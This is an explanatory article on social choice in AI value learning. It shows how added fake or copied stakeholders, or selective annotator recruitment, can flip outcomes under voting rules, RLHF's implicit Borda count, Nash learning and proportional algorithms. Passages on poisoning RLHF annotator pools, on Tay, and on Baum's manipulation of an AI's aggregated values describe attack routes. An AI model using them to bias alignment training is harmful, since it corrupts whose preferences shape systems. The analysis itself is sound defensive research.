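# Aggregating Preferences for AI Value Learning When Stakeholders Can Be Manufactured

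## What is the problem with counting stakeholders who can be added at will?

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment in which a system infers what it should aim at from evidence of people's preferences, instead of following an aim its designers wrote by hand. When the evidence comes from many people, they will disagree, so the system needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning their preferences into one objective. Aggregation rules are the central object of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. A stakeholder is anyone whose reported or inferred preferences the rule counts, and the stakeholder list is the set of all stakeholders at a given time.

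Proposals for aggregating preferences mostly take the list of stakeholders as given, but people can add to it. Someone can sign up under invented names, and if computer programs ever come to have preferences that deserve to be counted, their owner could make thousands of copies. A manufactured stakeholder is one that somebody adds to change the result, whether it is a false name or a real new mind.

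If sixty of a hundred people favour policy A and forty favour policy B, A wins under majority rule. But if a supporter of B can add twenty-one stakeholders who also favour B, then B wins 61 to 60, although none of the original hundred has changed their mind.

### What goes into an aggregation rule and what comes out

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, write an AI system with many stakeholders as a single function:

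$$f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n) = Y$$

Here X is the input to the system, such as a user's question, $P_i$ is stakeholder i's stated preferences about outputs, and Y is the output. The paper's example is a chatbot that helps secondary-school students find a university course. Education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and eight institutions each want prominence for their own agenda. The model takes n as given, except when testing whether a stakeholder could do better by staying away. It has no rule to stop a university from entering three of its faculties as separate stakeholders.

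An ordinal ranking records only the order in which someone places the options, while a numerical utility also records how much they prefer one to another. The ranking can be worked out from the utilities, but not the reverse. Suppose that each supporter of A in the example puts A one point ahead of B, and each supporter of B puts B two points ahead of A. A wins a majority vote 60 to 40, but B wins 80 to 60 when the points are added up, even though nobody has been added. Adding points requires one person's point to mean the same as another's, which is hard to check.

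Even when stakeholders only rank the options, the choice of voting rule can determine the outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives a case with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. The result depends on both the rule and the list of stakeholders, and someone has to choose both, so there is no single "will of the stakeholders" for a manufactured stakeholder to distort.

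### The rule inside RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its outputs. An annotator sees a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. From many of these ordinal judgments, the developers fit a reward model that gives every response a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

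The usual fitting method assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring response y to response y′ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where r is the score and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model. It treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale of quality. When annotators really do want different things, the same calculation becomes an election. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out which one. Write $P(y \succ y')$ for the share of the annotator population that prefers y to y′. The Borda score of a response, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, is its average share against a randomly drawn rival:

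$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[P(y \succ y')\right]$$

With unlimited data, and a reward model free to give each response any score, the fitted scores rank responses exactly by this number. This is because, at the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over rivals, equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

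P depends on who is in the population. If A and B are the only two responses and the hundred people in the example are the annotators, the fitted gap between the scores is the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41 in A's favour. Adding k people who prefer B changes it to the logarithm of 60/(40 + k), which falls to zero at k = 20 and then turns negative. In real training data, the Bradley–Terry loss sums over comparisons, not people, so an annotator who labels ten times as many pairs has ten times the weight, even without a second identity.

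RLHF is not always equivalent to the Borda count. Many developers first reduce the annotators' labels on each pair to a majority verdict, and Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF then ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majority contests they win. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. These differences affect how much an extra annotator can change the result, but the training method does not determine who the annotators are. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference"; the resulting score depends on the sampling scheme, the model of the labels and the loss function.

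In practice, developers choose whose preferences count. Conitzer and colleagues list the channels that earlier work used to recruit people, including the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, the freelance marketplace Upwork and labelling firms such as Scale AI. The stakeholders in an RLHF run are in effect the people who took the job, and they stand in for everyone the system will affect.

### The rule inside coherent extrapolated volition

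A much more ambitious proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), suggests that a hypothetical superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed in these ways together. The system would model each person's mind, extrapolate how it would change, and act where the resulting wishes agree.

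The aggregation happens in that last step, which he called coherence. Coherence increases as more humans agree and as they hold their wishes more strongly, and decreases as more disagree. A muddled preference of 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong and clear one of 10%. He was unsure of the details, and later in the same text he moved these rules from the initial design to a set of optional additions. But the number of people who agree matters in every version he describes, so the proposal needs a list of whom to count.

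His list was humanity's billions "as they exist today", though their combined volition might later extend citizenship to others, such as chimpanzees. A later outline, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, defends this boundary against wider ones. If people would on reflection want to count other mammals, their extrapolated wishes can bring that about, but a designer who includes them from the start may lock in a mistake. The dead will not object to being left out. People who distrust one another could also settle on "everyone now alive" without a fight.

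A comment on that page disputes the last claim. Its writer lists rival schemes, such as equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, weight by present influence in the world, or weight for the people who would have existed in future generations, and argues that none of them is an obvious one to agree on. The objection has force, since each scheme has natural supporters. Neither side discusses the fact that "existing humans" means those who exist when the system runs, so anyone who knows the date in advance can add people before then.

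### Three ways to change the list

The additions in the 60/40 example could come about in quite different ways, and the right response depends on which it was.

A fake identity, or sybil, is an extra name controlled by someone whom the rule already counts. Conitzer and colleagues remark that voting under several accounts is a real concern on the internet but not in a faculty meeting where people raise their hands. Some systems are so open that nobody needs fake identities to gain extra influence. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it in 2016, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities by returning repeatedly. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes Tay's rule as "vote early and often".

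People can also add stakeholders by creating real new minds. Governments have long tried to shape the makeup of the next generation by encouraging births in one group or sterilising members of another. Digital minds, which run on computer hardware, would make it fast and cheap to change a population, because producing another one could be as simple as copying software onto a new machine. The writer Wei Dai has imagined a Dr. Evil who uses this method to take control of coherent extrapolated volition.

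Selective recruitment and exclusion change which existing people are counted. Everyone on the list is real and has one entry, but somebody has picked them or kept others off. A developer might hire annotators only where B is popular, or campaigners might tell A's supporters the wrong date for the vote. In the example, removing 21 supporters of A helps B as much as adding 21 supporters of B. Exclusion can also follow from a defensible rule, such as a minimum age. About a quarter of all people are under fifteen, and a system that leaves them out will lean towards the views of older people.

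Now suppose that k is 30, so that B leads by 70 to 60. If the thirty are fake identities, the original count of 60 to 40 was right, and the dispute is about how many people there are, which is a question of fact. An honest official with perfect information could remove the thirty names without taking a vote from anyone entitled to one. Checking identities is difficult in practice, as it is in online surveys, but it is clear what a correct result would be.

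If the thirty are real new minds, the same official finds no fake entries to remove. There really are 130 stakeholders, and 70 of them favour B. Their creator's motive was bad, but they did not choose their creator, and people do not ordinarily lose the vote because their parents had them for a bad reason. Baum writes that copied AIs with standing "could easily drown out the human population", but that disenfranchising them merely for being numerous would resemble apartheid South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to a black majority. The comparison assumes that the copies have interests of their own and that each is a separate subject, which is disputed for a thousand identical programs. It does show why identity checks cannot settle the matter, since even a perfect check would let every copy through.

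Selective recruitment is a different problem because everyone on the list is real, so the remedy is to sample better or add the people who were left out.

### Standing, and who can tamper with it

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, divides the design of any such system into three choices. Standing is who or what counts, measurement is how the system finds out what each of them values (for example by ballot, survey or watching behaviour), and aggregation is how it combines the answers. Designers have to make all three choices before the system starts, because any collective decision about them would already need voters, a ballot and a rule. For example, American women first gained the vote because men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

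Adding k stakeholders raises a problem of standing, which is the question of whose preferences count. In the example, the result flips even though the measurement is accurate and the aggregation rule works as intended. Baum observes that most of the mathematics of social choice concerns aggregation. The AI ethics literature has focused mainly on measurement.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, argues that people can manipulate whose values an AI counts, how it measures them, and how it combines them. Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or group stakeholders as a gerrymanderer draws districts. Outsiders can hack the system to add or remove votes, or influence the designers. They can also change the society whose values the AI measures, without altering the design. In his most extreme example, one country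 builds an AI that will follow the values of everyone alive, and a rival country, which has spent its money on weapons, kills the builders' entire population. The AI, working as designed, then follows the killers' values.

He claims that earlier work overlooked the challenge. That seems fair for AI ethics but less so for computer science, where researchers had been studying since 2001 what a participant can gain by using several names. He also writes that AI systems built on social choice are few and are used mainly for research. If RLHF is an aggregation rule, as Halpern and colleagues, among others, now hold, such systems were already widely used when he wrote.

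Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts the aggregate in a direction the actor likes, which includes good actions such as the campaign for women's suffrage. He offers three tests to tell good manipulation from bad: whether the existing collective process supports the action, whether the action improves how the process specifies standing, measurement or aggregation, and whether the action is right under an independent ethical theory. Killing opponents is neutral on the second test if standing belongs to all living adults, because the dead no longer have standing. Baum does not apply this test to creating stakeholders, but the result is the same. If standing belongs to every existing mind, a person who makes thirty more has broken no rule about standing. An objection has to rest on some other law or on a moral view from outside the voting procedure.

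### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Baum points out that telling the AI to maximise welfare instead of counting votes changes little, because copies of digital minds could dominate a welfare total that includes them, just as they could dominate a vote. The two cases still raise different questions.

One question is how to weigh the preferences of a fixed list of stakeholders, where the dispute is over majorities, intensities of preference and minority protection. Another is how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, which is the subject of population ethics, a branch of moral philosophy. "One person, one vote" answers only the first question. It gives each of 130 stakeholders an equal say, but it doesn't establish whether going from 100 to 130 was good.

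Yudkowsky imagines the extrapolated majority approving a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them. The rule harms none of the six billion voters, and only the minority who care about fairness oppose it. The result may reflect the voters' preferences perfectly, but the victims have no vote because they do not exist yet. Giving them one in advance would also be strange, since whether they ever exist depends on how the vote goes.

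Fake identities raise only the question of how to weigh preferences, because they add no one whose life could go well or badly. Real new minds also raise the question of whether it was good to create them. In the example, adding thirty supporters of B changes both the vote count and the outcomes being compared. A with 100 people is no longer an option, and the choice is now between A and B with 130 people each. Someone may welcome the thirty because their lives are worth having, yet deny that creating them should have decided the policy. It is also consistent to accept B's victory, on the grounds that every existing mind gets an equal vote, and think that creating the thirty was wrong.

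## How much influence does each added stakeholder gain under common rules?

Depending on the aggregation rule, one extra stakeholder can have no effect, shift the result by a fraction of a percentage point, or determine the whole decision. The comparison below starts with the electorate of sixty supporters of A and forty of B, then adds k more supporters of B. The calculations for this electorate and its variants are original and follow from each rule's definition. Published results are credited to their authors by name.

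### Majority votes and random draws

Under majority rule, B trails by 20 votes and so needs 21 added supporters to win. The first 19 don't change the outcome, and the 20th only produces a tie. A side that is behind by d votes always needs d + 1 additions, whatever the size of the electorate. If a hundred million people vote and A leads by 20, 21 additions still change the winner.

Random dictatorship draws one stakeholder at random and adopts that person's first choice. The probability of B is

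$$\frac{40+k}{100+k}$$

which is 40% at the start, about 50% at k = 21 and 94% at k = 900. The first addition raises B's chance by 0.6 percentage points and the nine-hundredth by about 0.006. Getting B to 99% takes 5,900 additions, and no number gets it to 100%, because A's sixty supporters stay in the draw. The rule is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, but every added supporter of B raises B's chance a little. What matters here is the added share of the electorate, so 21 additions among a hundred million people would achieve almost nothing.

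### Positions on a line

Some decisions have a natural scale, such as how strict a content filter should be. Suppose n honest stakeholders each report a position from 0 to 100 and the rule picks the median, the middle report. Then k fakes join and all report 100. Half of the n + k reports now lie at or below the median, and as long as k is smaller than n, those are all honest, because the fakes sit at the top. The median therefore moves to the honest report at quantile

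$$\frac{n+k}{2n}$$

With 100 honest reports, adding 20 fakes above all of them moves the median from the 50th to the 60th percentile of honest opinion, and adding 50 moves it to the 75th. A fake report reaches the middle only when there are as many fakes as honest reports. With 100 fakes, one of the two middle reports is fake, and with 101, the single middle report is fake.

This looks much safer than a majority vote, but only because honest opinions are spread out. If sixty people report 0 and forty report 100, the 50th and 60th percentiles are both 0 and the next report is 100. The median then stays at 0 through k = 20 and jumps to 100 at k = 21, just as the result would under majority rule.

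A mean has no such protection if people can report any number. When n honest reports average m, one newcomer who wants the mean to be t can report

$$x = t + n(t-m)$$

If a hundred reports average 40, a newcomer who wants the mean to be 90 can report 5,090. A cap on reports prevents this. With A at 0, B at 100 and k newcomers all reporting the cap of 100, the mean is 100 times (40 + k)/(100 + k). That fraction is also B's chance of being chosen under random dictatorship, which picks A or B by lot, whereas the mean is a compromise between them.

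### Adding up utilities, and protecting the worst-off

A utilitarian rule gives each stakeholder i a numerical utility $u_i(x)$ for every option x and picks the option with the largest sum. Suppose k identical stakeholders join, each with utilities v. The new total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x) + k\,v(x)$$

which is also the total after a single person joins with utilities k times as large. In a sum, multiplying people and exaggerating preferences are the same operation. If everyone puts their favourite one point ahead, A leads 60 to 40. Twenty-one newcomers who each report one point for B bring it to 61, and so does one newcomer who reports 21 points. An existing supporter of B could do it without any newcomer by raising their own report from 1 to 22.

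The usual defence against exaggeration is to put everyone on the same scale, for example by giving each person's best option a 1 and their worst a 0. Multiplying all of one's utilities by 21 then has no effect, because the rescaling undoes it. But 21 separate stakeholders with the same favourite option still give it 21 points, since each of them is already on the common scale. Preventing this too would require evidence that the 21 are connected, and their reports don't provide it because they look just like those of 21 strangers who happen to agree.

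An egalitarian rule ignores numbers altogether and picks the option that is best for whoever does worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the idea to language models with the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(y,x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]$$

Here π is the model, u runs over groups of people, $r_u$ is how much group u likes response y to prompt x, and the last term keeps π close to the model that training started from.

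If A gives its own supporters 10 and B's supporters 5, while B gives its supporters 10 and A's supporters 4, a maximin rule picks A because its worst-off people get 5, compared with 4 under B. If one newcomer then reports 0 from A and 10 from B, the minimum under A drops to 0 and B wins. Adding a thousand more such newcomers, or a thousand more supporters of A, would not change that result. Rescaling every report to run from 0 to 1 helps only partly. As long as A and B each have at least one supporter, the best lottery for the worst-off is a coin toss between them, so a single newcomer who favours B would halve A's probability even if a hundred people had unanimously favoured A. The *MaxMin-RLHF* objective protects groups, so the newcomer would first have to count as a group, and how hard that is depends on how the developers sort people.

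A milder version sets a floor under each person's welfare and maximises the total subject to those floors. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that this amounts to maximising a weighted sum in which stakeholder n has weight $w_n + \eta_n$. The extra weight $\eta_n$ is positive only for stakeholders who would otherwise fall below the floor. They computed the result for 2,387 annotators' real preferences over chatbot responses. Nobody fell below the floor, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose, because protecting the few annotators who needed it left everyone else worse off. The annotators were sincere, but someone inventing a stakeholder would aim to put it in the same position as those few.

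### The Borda count inside RLHF

In an election with m options, the Borda count gives an option m − 1 points for each ballot that ranks it first, m − 2 for each that ranks it second, and so on down to 0 for last place. An option's points on a ballot equal the number of rivals it beats there, so the count ranks options by their average win rate. RLHF's standard reward model does the same. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for a model that learns from people who disagree. Their proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give each option any score, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a small penalty on large scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the match between predicted and actual win rates back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

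Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda count is an average of percentiles. Each person contributes the share of all options that they like less than this one, which is a number between 0 and 1 however strongly they feel. RLHF therefore puts everyone on a common scale, though nobody decided that it should. A person gets no extra weight for feeling strongly but can get it by creating extra accounts. Ignoring the strength of preferences can do harm even when everyone is honest. In one of their examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off customers, who mildly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. It learns to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the minority who need it.

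Borda also gives added ballots a bonus. A newcomer can rank B first and also push A to the bottom, below an option that nobody wants. Suppose there is a third option, C, which all hundred honest stakeholders rank last:

| Ballots | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 rank A, B, C | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 rank B, A, C | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Honest total | 160 | 140 | 0 |
| 11 added ballots rank B, C, A | 0 | 22 | 11 |
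| New total | 160 | 162 | 11 |

Each newcomer who sincerely ranks B, A, C closes A's 20-point lead by one point, so B needs 21 of them to win, or eleven if they bury A by ranking it last. With m options, of which everyone sincerely prefers A and B to the rest, a ballot that ranks B first and A last closes the gap by m − 1 points. At 22 options, a single added ballot therefore overturns the 60/40 majority. Language models choose among far more than 22 responses, although an annotator who judges only a few pairs cannot bury A under all of them.

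B needs no newcomers if its forty supporters honestly prefer C to A, because it already wins by 140 points to 120. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested a five-person version of this case by fine-tuning the small language model Gemma 2 2B on 2,048 synthetic comparisons of colours. Three people ranked blue first, then red, then green, and two ranked red first, then green, then blue. After RLHF, the model answered red almost every time. When they removed green, it answered blue.

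What a higher score does to the model's behaviour depends on how hard the developers optimise. In the standard formulation, the trained model produces response y with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the model before this stage and β sets how far training may move it. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a large β turns even a small gap in scores into a large shift in probability. In the 60/40 example, with a base model that produces A and B equally often, the odds of A against B are

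$$\left(\frac{60}{40+k}\right)^{\beta}$$

At β = 1 these are the odds under random dictatorship, and going from k = 10 to k = 30 raises B's probability from 45% to 54%. At β = 10 the same twenty additions raise it from 14% to 82%. As β grows without limit, the formula becomes majority rule. The same annotators and labels can give an added stakeholder either a small, steady influence or a nearly all-or-nothing one, depending on the training setting β.

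Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version of the β = 1 case. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of a response, and that the training questions resemble those the model receives in use. Under these assumptions, pooled RLHF has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as drawing a random annotator for each question and following that annotator's choice. If annotators always pick the response they prefer, and each supplies the same share of labels on every question, this procedure is random dictatorship, with each person's chance of being drawn equal to their share of the labels.

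Those shares can also differ from question to question, which helps anyone who concentrates their effort. If a hundred annotators each judge one pair on each of fifty topics, a newcomer who contributes fifty labels on one topic supplies about 1% of all labels, but a third of the labels on that topic. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, gives such differences in who annotates which pairs as one reason the Borda result may not hold exactly in deployed systems.

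### Learning from pairwise contests

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's own ranking is consistent. Suppose forty people rank R, B, G, another forty rank B, G, R, and another forty rank G, R, B. Then R beats B, B beats G, and G beats R, each by 80 to 40. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because scores put the options in a single order.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores by training a model to win pairwise contests. It looks for the response distribution π with the best worst-case win rate:

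$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. Social choice theorists had described the solution since the 1960s under the name of maximal lottery. Let M(y, y′) be the number of people who prefer y to y′ minus the number who prefer y′ to y. A distribution p over options is a maximal lottery if

$$p^{\top} M q \geq 0 \quad \text{for every distribution } q$$

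so that no rival distribution beats it on average.

The two definitions give the same distribution. When nobody is indifferent, a win rate is one half plus the average margin divided by twice the number of people, so the distribution with the best worst-case win rate also has the best worst-case margin. Because the contest is symmetric, either side could tie by copying the other, so the best margin anyone can guarantee is zero, as the definition of a maximal lottery requires. Maura-Rivero and colleagues extend the proof to people who are indifferent between some options, provided they choose between those options at random.

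When A and B are the only options, any distribution that sometimes picks A loses to "always B" once B has a majority. The maximal lottery therefore switches to B at k = 21, as majority rule does. It also switches at 21 in the three-option table above, because burying A below C does not help B in its contest with A.

The effect is different when majority preferences form a cycle. The maximal lottery for the 120 people above gives each option a probability of one third. If k more people join who rank R, B, G, then R and G each have probability (40 + k)/(120 + k), and B has (40 − k)/(120 + k). At k = 20, R and G have 43% each and B has 14%, so the newcomers' last choice gains as much as their first. At k = 39, R is just under 50%. At k = 40, R ties with G in a pairwise vote, and at k = 41 it beats both other options and gets all the probability.

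In the Gemma experiments, a training method based on this idea answered blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option. When preferences formed a cycle among three colours, it gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. These toy tests only asked for a favourite colour and kept the simulated population fixed throughout each run. The method is stable when options are added, but an added voter who breaks a tie can still change the whole result.

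### Giving each group its share

RLHF and Nash learning can both hand an almost evenly split population entirely to one side. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, treat this as a failure and propose two axioms to exclude it. Let $w_i$ be the share of evaluators whose first choice is option i, and let π(i) be the probability that the trained model produces i. Population-proportional alignment requires that

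$$\frac{\pi(i)}{w_i} \geq \alpha \quad \text{for every option } i \text{ with } w_i > 0$$

where α is greater than zero and may depend on the population. At α = 1 every option has exactly its share.

Their other axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by lying. If the people whose favourite is i change the rankings they report, and nobody else does, then the new probability of i must satisfy

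$$\pi'(i) \leq \gamma_1 w_i + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 > 0, \quad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$$

The right-hand side reaches 1 only when $w_i$ does, so a group can make its favourite certain only if it is the whole population.

Choosing the Borda winner violates both axioms for all values of α and γ, and so do maximal lotteries. The proof that Borda violates the manipulability axiom uses three groups. Thirty per cent rank the options 1, 2, 3, while 45% rank them 2, 1, 3 and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Option 1 wins with an average of 1.3 points to option 2's 1.2. If the 45% pretend to rank option 1 last, its average falls to 0.85 and option 2 wins.

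Random dictatorship meets both axioms in their strongest form. It also satisfies two older axioms, monotonicity and Pareto efficiency. Monotonicity means that moving an option up someone's ranking never lowers its probability, and Pareto efficiency means that an option everyone prefers to another gets at least as much probability. Borda also satisfies these two, while maximal lotteries fail monotonicity. But random dictatorship requires people's first choices, which pairwise comparisons do not reveal. For example, a population split equally among the rankings 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 3-1-2 produces the same pairwise percentages as a population where two thirds rank 1-2-3 and one third rank 3-2-1. Option 2 is the first choice of a third of the people in the first population and of nobody in the second. The result of Wojtowicz and colleagues is consistent with this, because it concerns choices between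 two responses at a time, where a comparison does reveal the first choice.

Since the true shares are out of reach, Kim and colleagues work with upper limits. Let $u_i$ be option i's share of the vote in its worst pairwise contest. Everyone whose favourite is i votes for it in every contest, so $w_i$ cannot be larger than $u_i$. Their algorithm gives each option a probability in proportion to its limit:

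$$\pi(i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

This satisfies all four axioms. The ratio π(i)/$w_i$ is at least one divided by the sum of the limits, which developers can compute from the comparisons. With M options, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee a ratio above 2/M for every population. A variant of the algorithm has a setting β, separate from the β of RLHF, that shifts probability towards the options with the highest limits. When β is very high, an option that beats all others head to head gets all the probability. The variant then loses proportionality, and Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can be proportional and also always give such an option all the probability.

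The limit on manipulation comes from the people who do not take part in it. However group i ranks the other options, their supporters still vote for them, so the limits of those options add up to at least $1 - w_i$. It follows that

$$\pi'(i) \leq \frac{u_i}{u_i + 1 - w_i} \leq \frac{1 + w_i}{2}$$

In the three-option example with A, B and C, adding k newcomers who rank B first gives B a probability of (40 + k)/(100 + k) under the algorithm, whether or not they bury A. Eleven newcomers who bury A are enough to make B win under Borda, but under this algorithm they raise B's probability from 40% to 46%.

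But the bound depends on $w_i$, the group's share of the population, which a manufacturer of stakeholders can inflate. For B's original forty supporters, the cap of (1 + $w_i$)/2 is 70%. With 21 additions it rises to 75%, and with 900 it rises to 97%, while B's actual probability rises to 94%. The theorem covers cases where the group changes its answers but its share stays fixed. Someone who adds stakeholders can answer every question truthfully on their behalf without violating the axiom.

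Kim and colleagues tested the proportional algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset, drawing 100,000 pairwise comparisons in each of 50 runs. They measured the win rate, which is how often people preferred the system's pick to a random film. They also measured α, the lowest ratio, across all films, of a film's probability of being picked to the share of people whose favourite it is. RLHF had a win rate of 77.8% and Nash learning 77.1%, both with α = 0. The proportional algorithm had a win rate of 59.9% and α = 0.49, but raising its parameter β increased the win rate to 77.8% and reduced α to 0. When one group misreported its preferences, the probability of its favourite film being picked rose by an average of 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under Nash learning and 0.0009 under the proportional algorithm at β = 1.

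Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to compare their proportional method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. On questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated evaluators, the proportional method reached α = 0.088 and a win rate of 62% against the original model, while DPO had α = 0 and 86%. Even with the method designed for proportionality, the least well-served group got under a tenth of its share. The next experiment used 52,000 general prompts and two simulated groups, with 80% and 20% of the population. When the groups differed over a friendly or unfriendly style, α was 0.50 for the proportional method and 0.38 for DPO. When they differed over simple or expert answers, α was 0.14 and 0.13, a difference too small to mean much. Kim and colleagues attributed the weak effect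 to noise from the model that sorted responses into groups. In the manipulation test, evaluators changed their answers but none were added, so the experiments do not measure resistance to added stakeholders.

The table compares the rules, with 100 honest stakeholders in each case.

| Rule | Added stakeholders needed | How influence grows |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 21 | Jumps at the tie |
| Random dictatorship | 21 for about even odds, 900 for 94% | Gradually, by less each time |
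| Median of positions | 101 for full capture if honest reports are spread out, 21 if they split 60/40 between the two ends | Gradually if spread out, otherwise jumps |
| Mean, any report allowed | 1 | Jumps any distance |
| Mean, capped reports | 21 to pass the midpoint | Gradually, by less each time |
| Sum of utilities, no common scale | 1 who reports 21 points | Jumps |
| Sum of utilities, common scale | 21 | Jumps at the tie |
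| Best for the worst-off | 1 with an extreme complaint | Jumps once, then stops |
| Borda count, three options | 21 sincere, or 11 who bury A | Jumps at the tie |
| RLHF, two options | 21 to pass even odds | Gradually at β = 1, close to a jump at high β |
| Maximal lottery | 21 | Jumps, but partly gradual when majorities form a circle |
| Proportional algorithm of Kim and colleagues | 21 for about even odds, 900 for 94% | Gradually, by less each time |

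## Why do the standard axioms for growing electorates reward numbers?

The rules compared above differ in how quickly added ballots take effect, but nearly all of them eventually let B overtake A. The theory of variable-population rules, which give a result for every possible number of stakeholders, explains why. Theorists judge these rules by axioms, which are properties they think a good rule should have. A few of these axioms look harmless individually, but any rule that satisfies them together must count ballots.

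*Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* (Myerson, 1995) describes an electorate by a list α of how many people cast each possible ballot. F(α) is the set of winning options, which has more than one member if there is a tie. Joining electorates α and β gives α + β, and nα is the electorate in which every ballot appears n times as often. Because α contains no names, this notation already assumes anonymity, meaning that the result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot. Theorists usually also require neutrality, meaning that the rule treats all options alike.

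### Three axioms about size

Reinforcement concerns two groups that vote separately, such as two districts. If any option wins in both, the options that win in both should be exactly the winners when the districts merge:

$$F(\alpha)\cap F(\beta)\neq\emptyset \;\Rightarrow\; F(\alpha+\beta)=F(\alpha)\cap F(\beta)$$

It would be odd if a candidate carried both halves of a city and lost the city.

Replication invariance requires that multiplying every ballot by the same number changes nothing:

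$$F(n\alpha)=F(\alpha)$$

A country with twice the population and the same split of opinion should choose the same policy. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, call this property homogeneity. It follows from reinforcement, because an electorate chooses the same policy as a copy of itself.

Continuity requires that for any two electorates α and β there is a number N such that

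$$F(n\alpha+\beta)\subseteq F(\alpha)\quad\text{for every } n>N$$

In other words, enough copies of one electorate decide the result against any fixed opposition, which can at most break a tie. Myerson calls this the overwhelming-majority axiom. As n grows, the β bloc becomes a vanishing share of the electorate, and he thinks such a bloc should not overturn everyone else's decision. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) gives the same reason.

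This axiom guarantees victory to anyone who can make enough copies, even if the copies aren't unanimous. Suppose a supporter of B can copy only a particular group of three people, two of whom favour B and one A. After n copies of the group have joined the original hundred voters, A has 60 + n votes and B has 40 + 2n. B wins once n reaches 21, even though 21 of the 63 newcomers then vote for A.

Recent work still relies on versions of this axiom. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) weakens it because rules that always pick a single winner must break ties and so cannot be fully continuous. Even under the weakened axiom, a rule cannot completely ignore a group if enough duplicates of that group join.

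### From the axioms to counting

When there are only two options, majority rule follows from the other axioms without continuity. If one person supports A and another supports B, anonymity and neutrality require a tie. By reinforcement, any number of such pairs must also tie. The 60/40 electorate consists of forty pairs and twenty more people who want A. If a person who decides alone gets their own choice, then by reinforcement those twenty people together get A. Combining them with the forty pairs gives {A, B} ∩ {A} = {A}, so A wins.

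Adding 21 supporters of B gives sixty pairs with one supporter of B left over, so the same steps make B the winner. Anyone who thinks this victory is illegitimate has to reject one of the premises or deny that the 21 belonged on the list.

With three or more options, these axioms and continuity lead to scoring rules. A scoring rule gives each option i a fixed number of points $S_i(v)$ for every ballot v and elects the option with the largest total:

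$$F(\alpha)=\arg\max_i \sum_v S_i(v)\,\alpha(v)$$

Plurality voting, which gives one point to each person's first choice, and the Borda count, which RLHF reproduces with unlimited data, are both scoring rules. In 1973 Smith proved that every neutral procedure satisfying his version of reinforcement is a generalised point system, and that it is an ordinary point system if it is also continuous. In 1975 H. Peyton Young proved the matching result for rules that pick winners. As Brandt and colleagues restate it, when there is no limit on the number of potential voters, an anonymous, neutral and continuous rule satisfies reinforcement if and only if it is a scoring rule.

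Smith and Young assumed that each ballot ranks the options. Myerson showed that any finite set of possible ballots works, so his theorem also covers approval voting, where people tick every option they find acceptable, and would cover a fixed questionnaire of pairwise comparisons.

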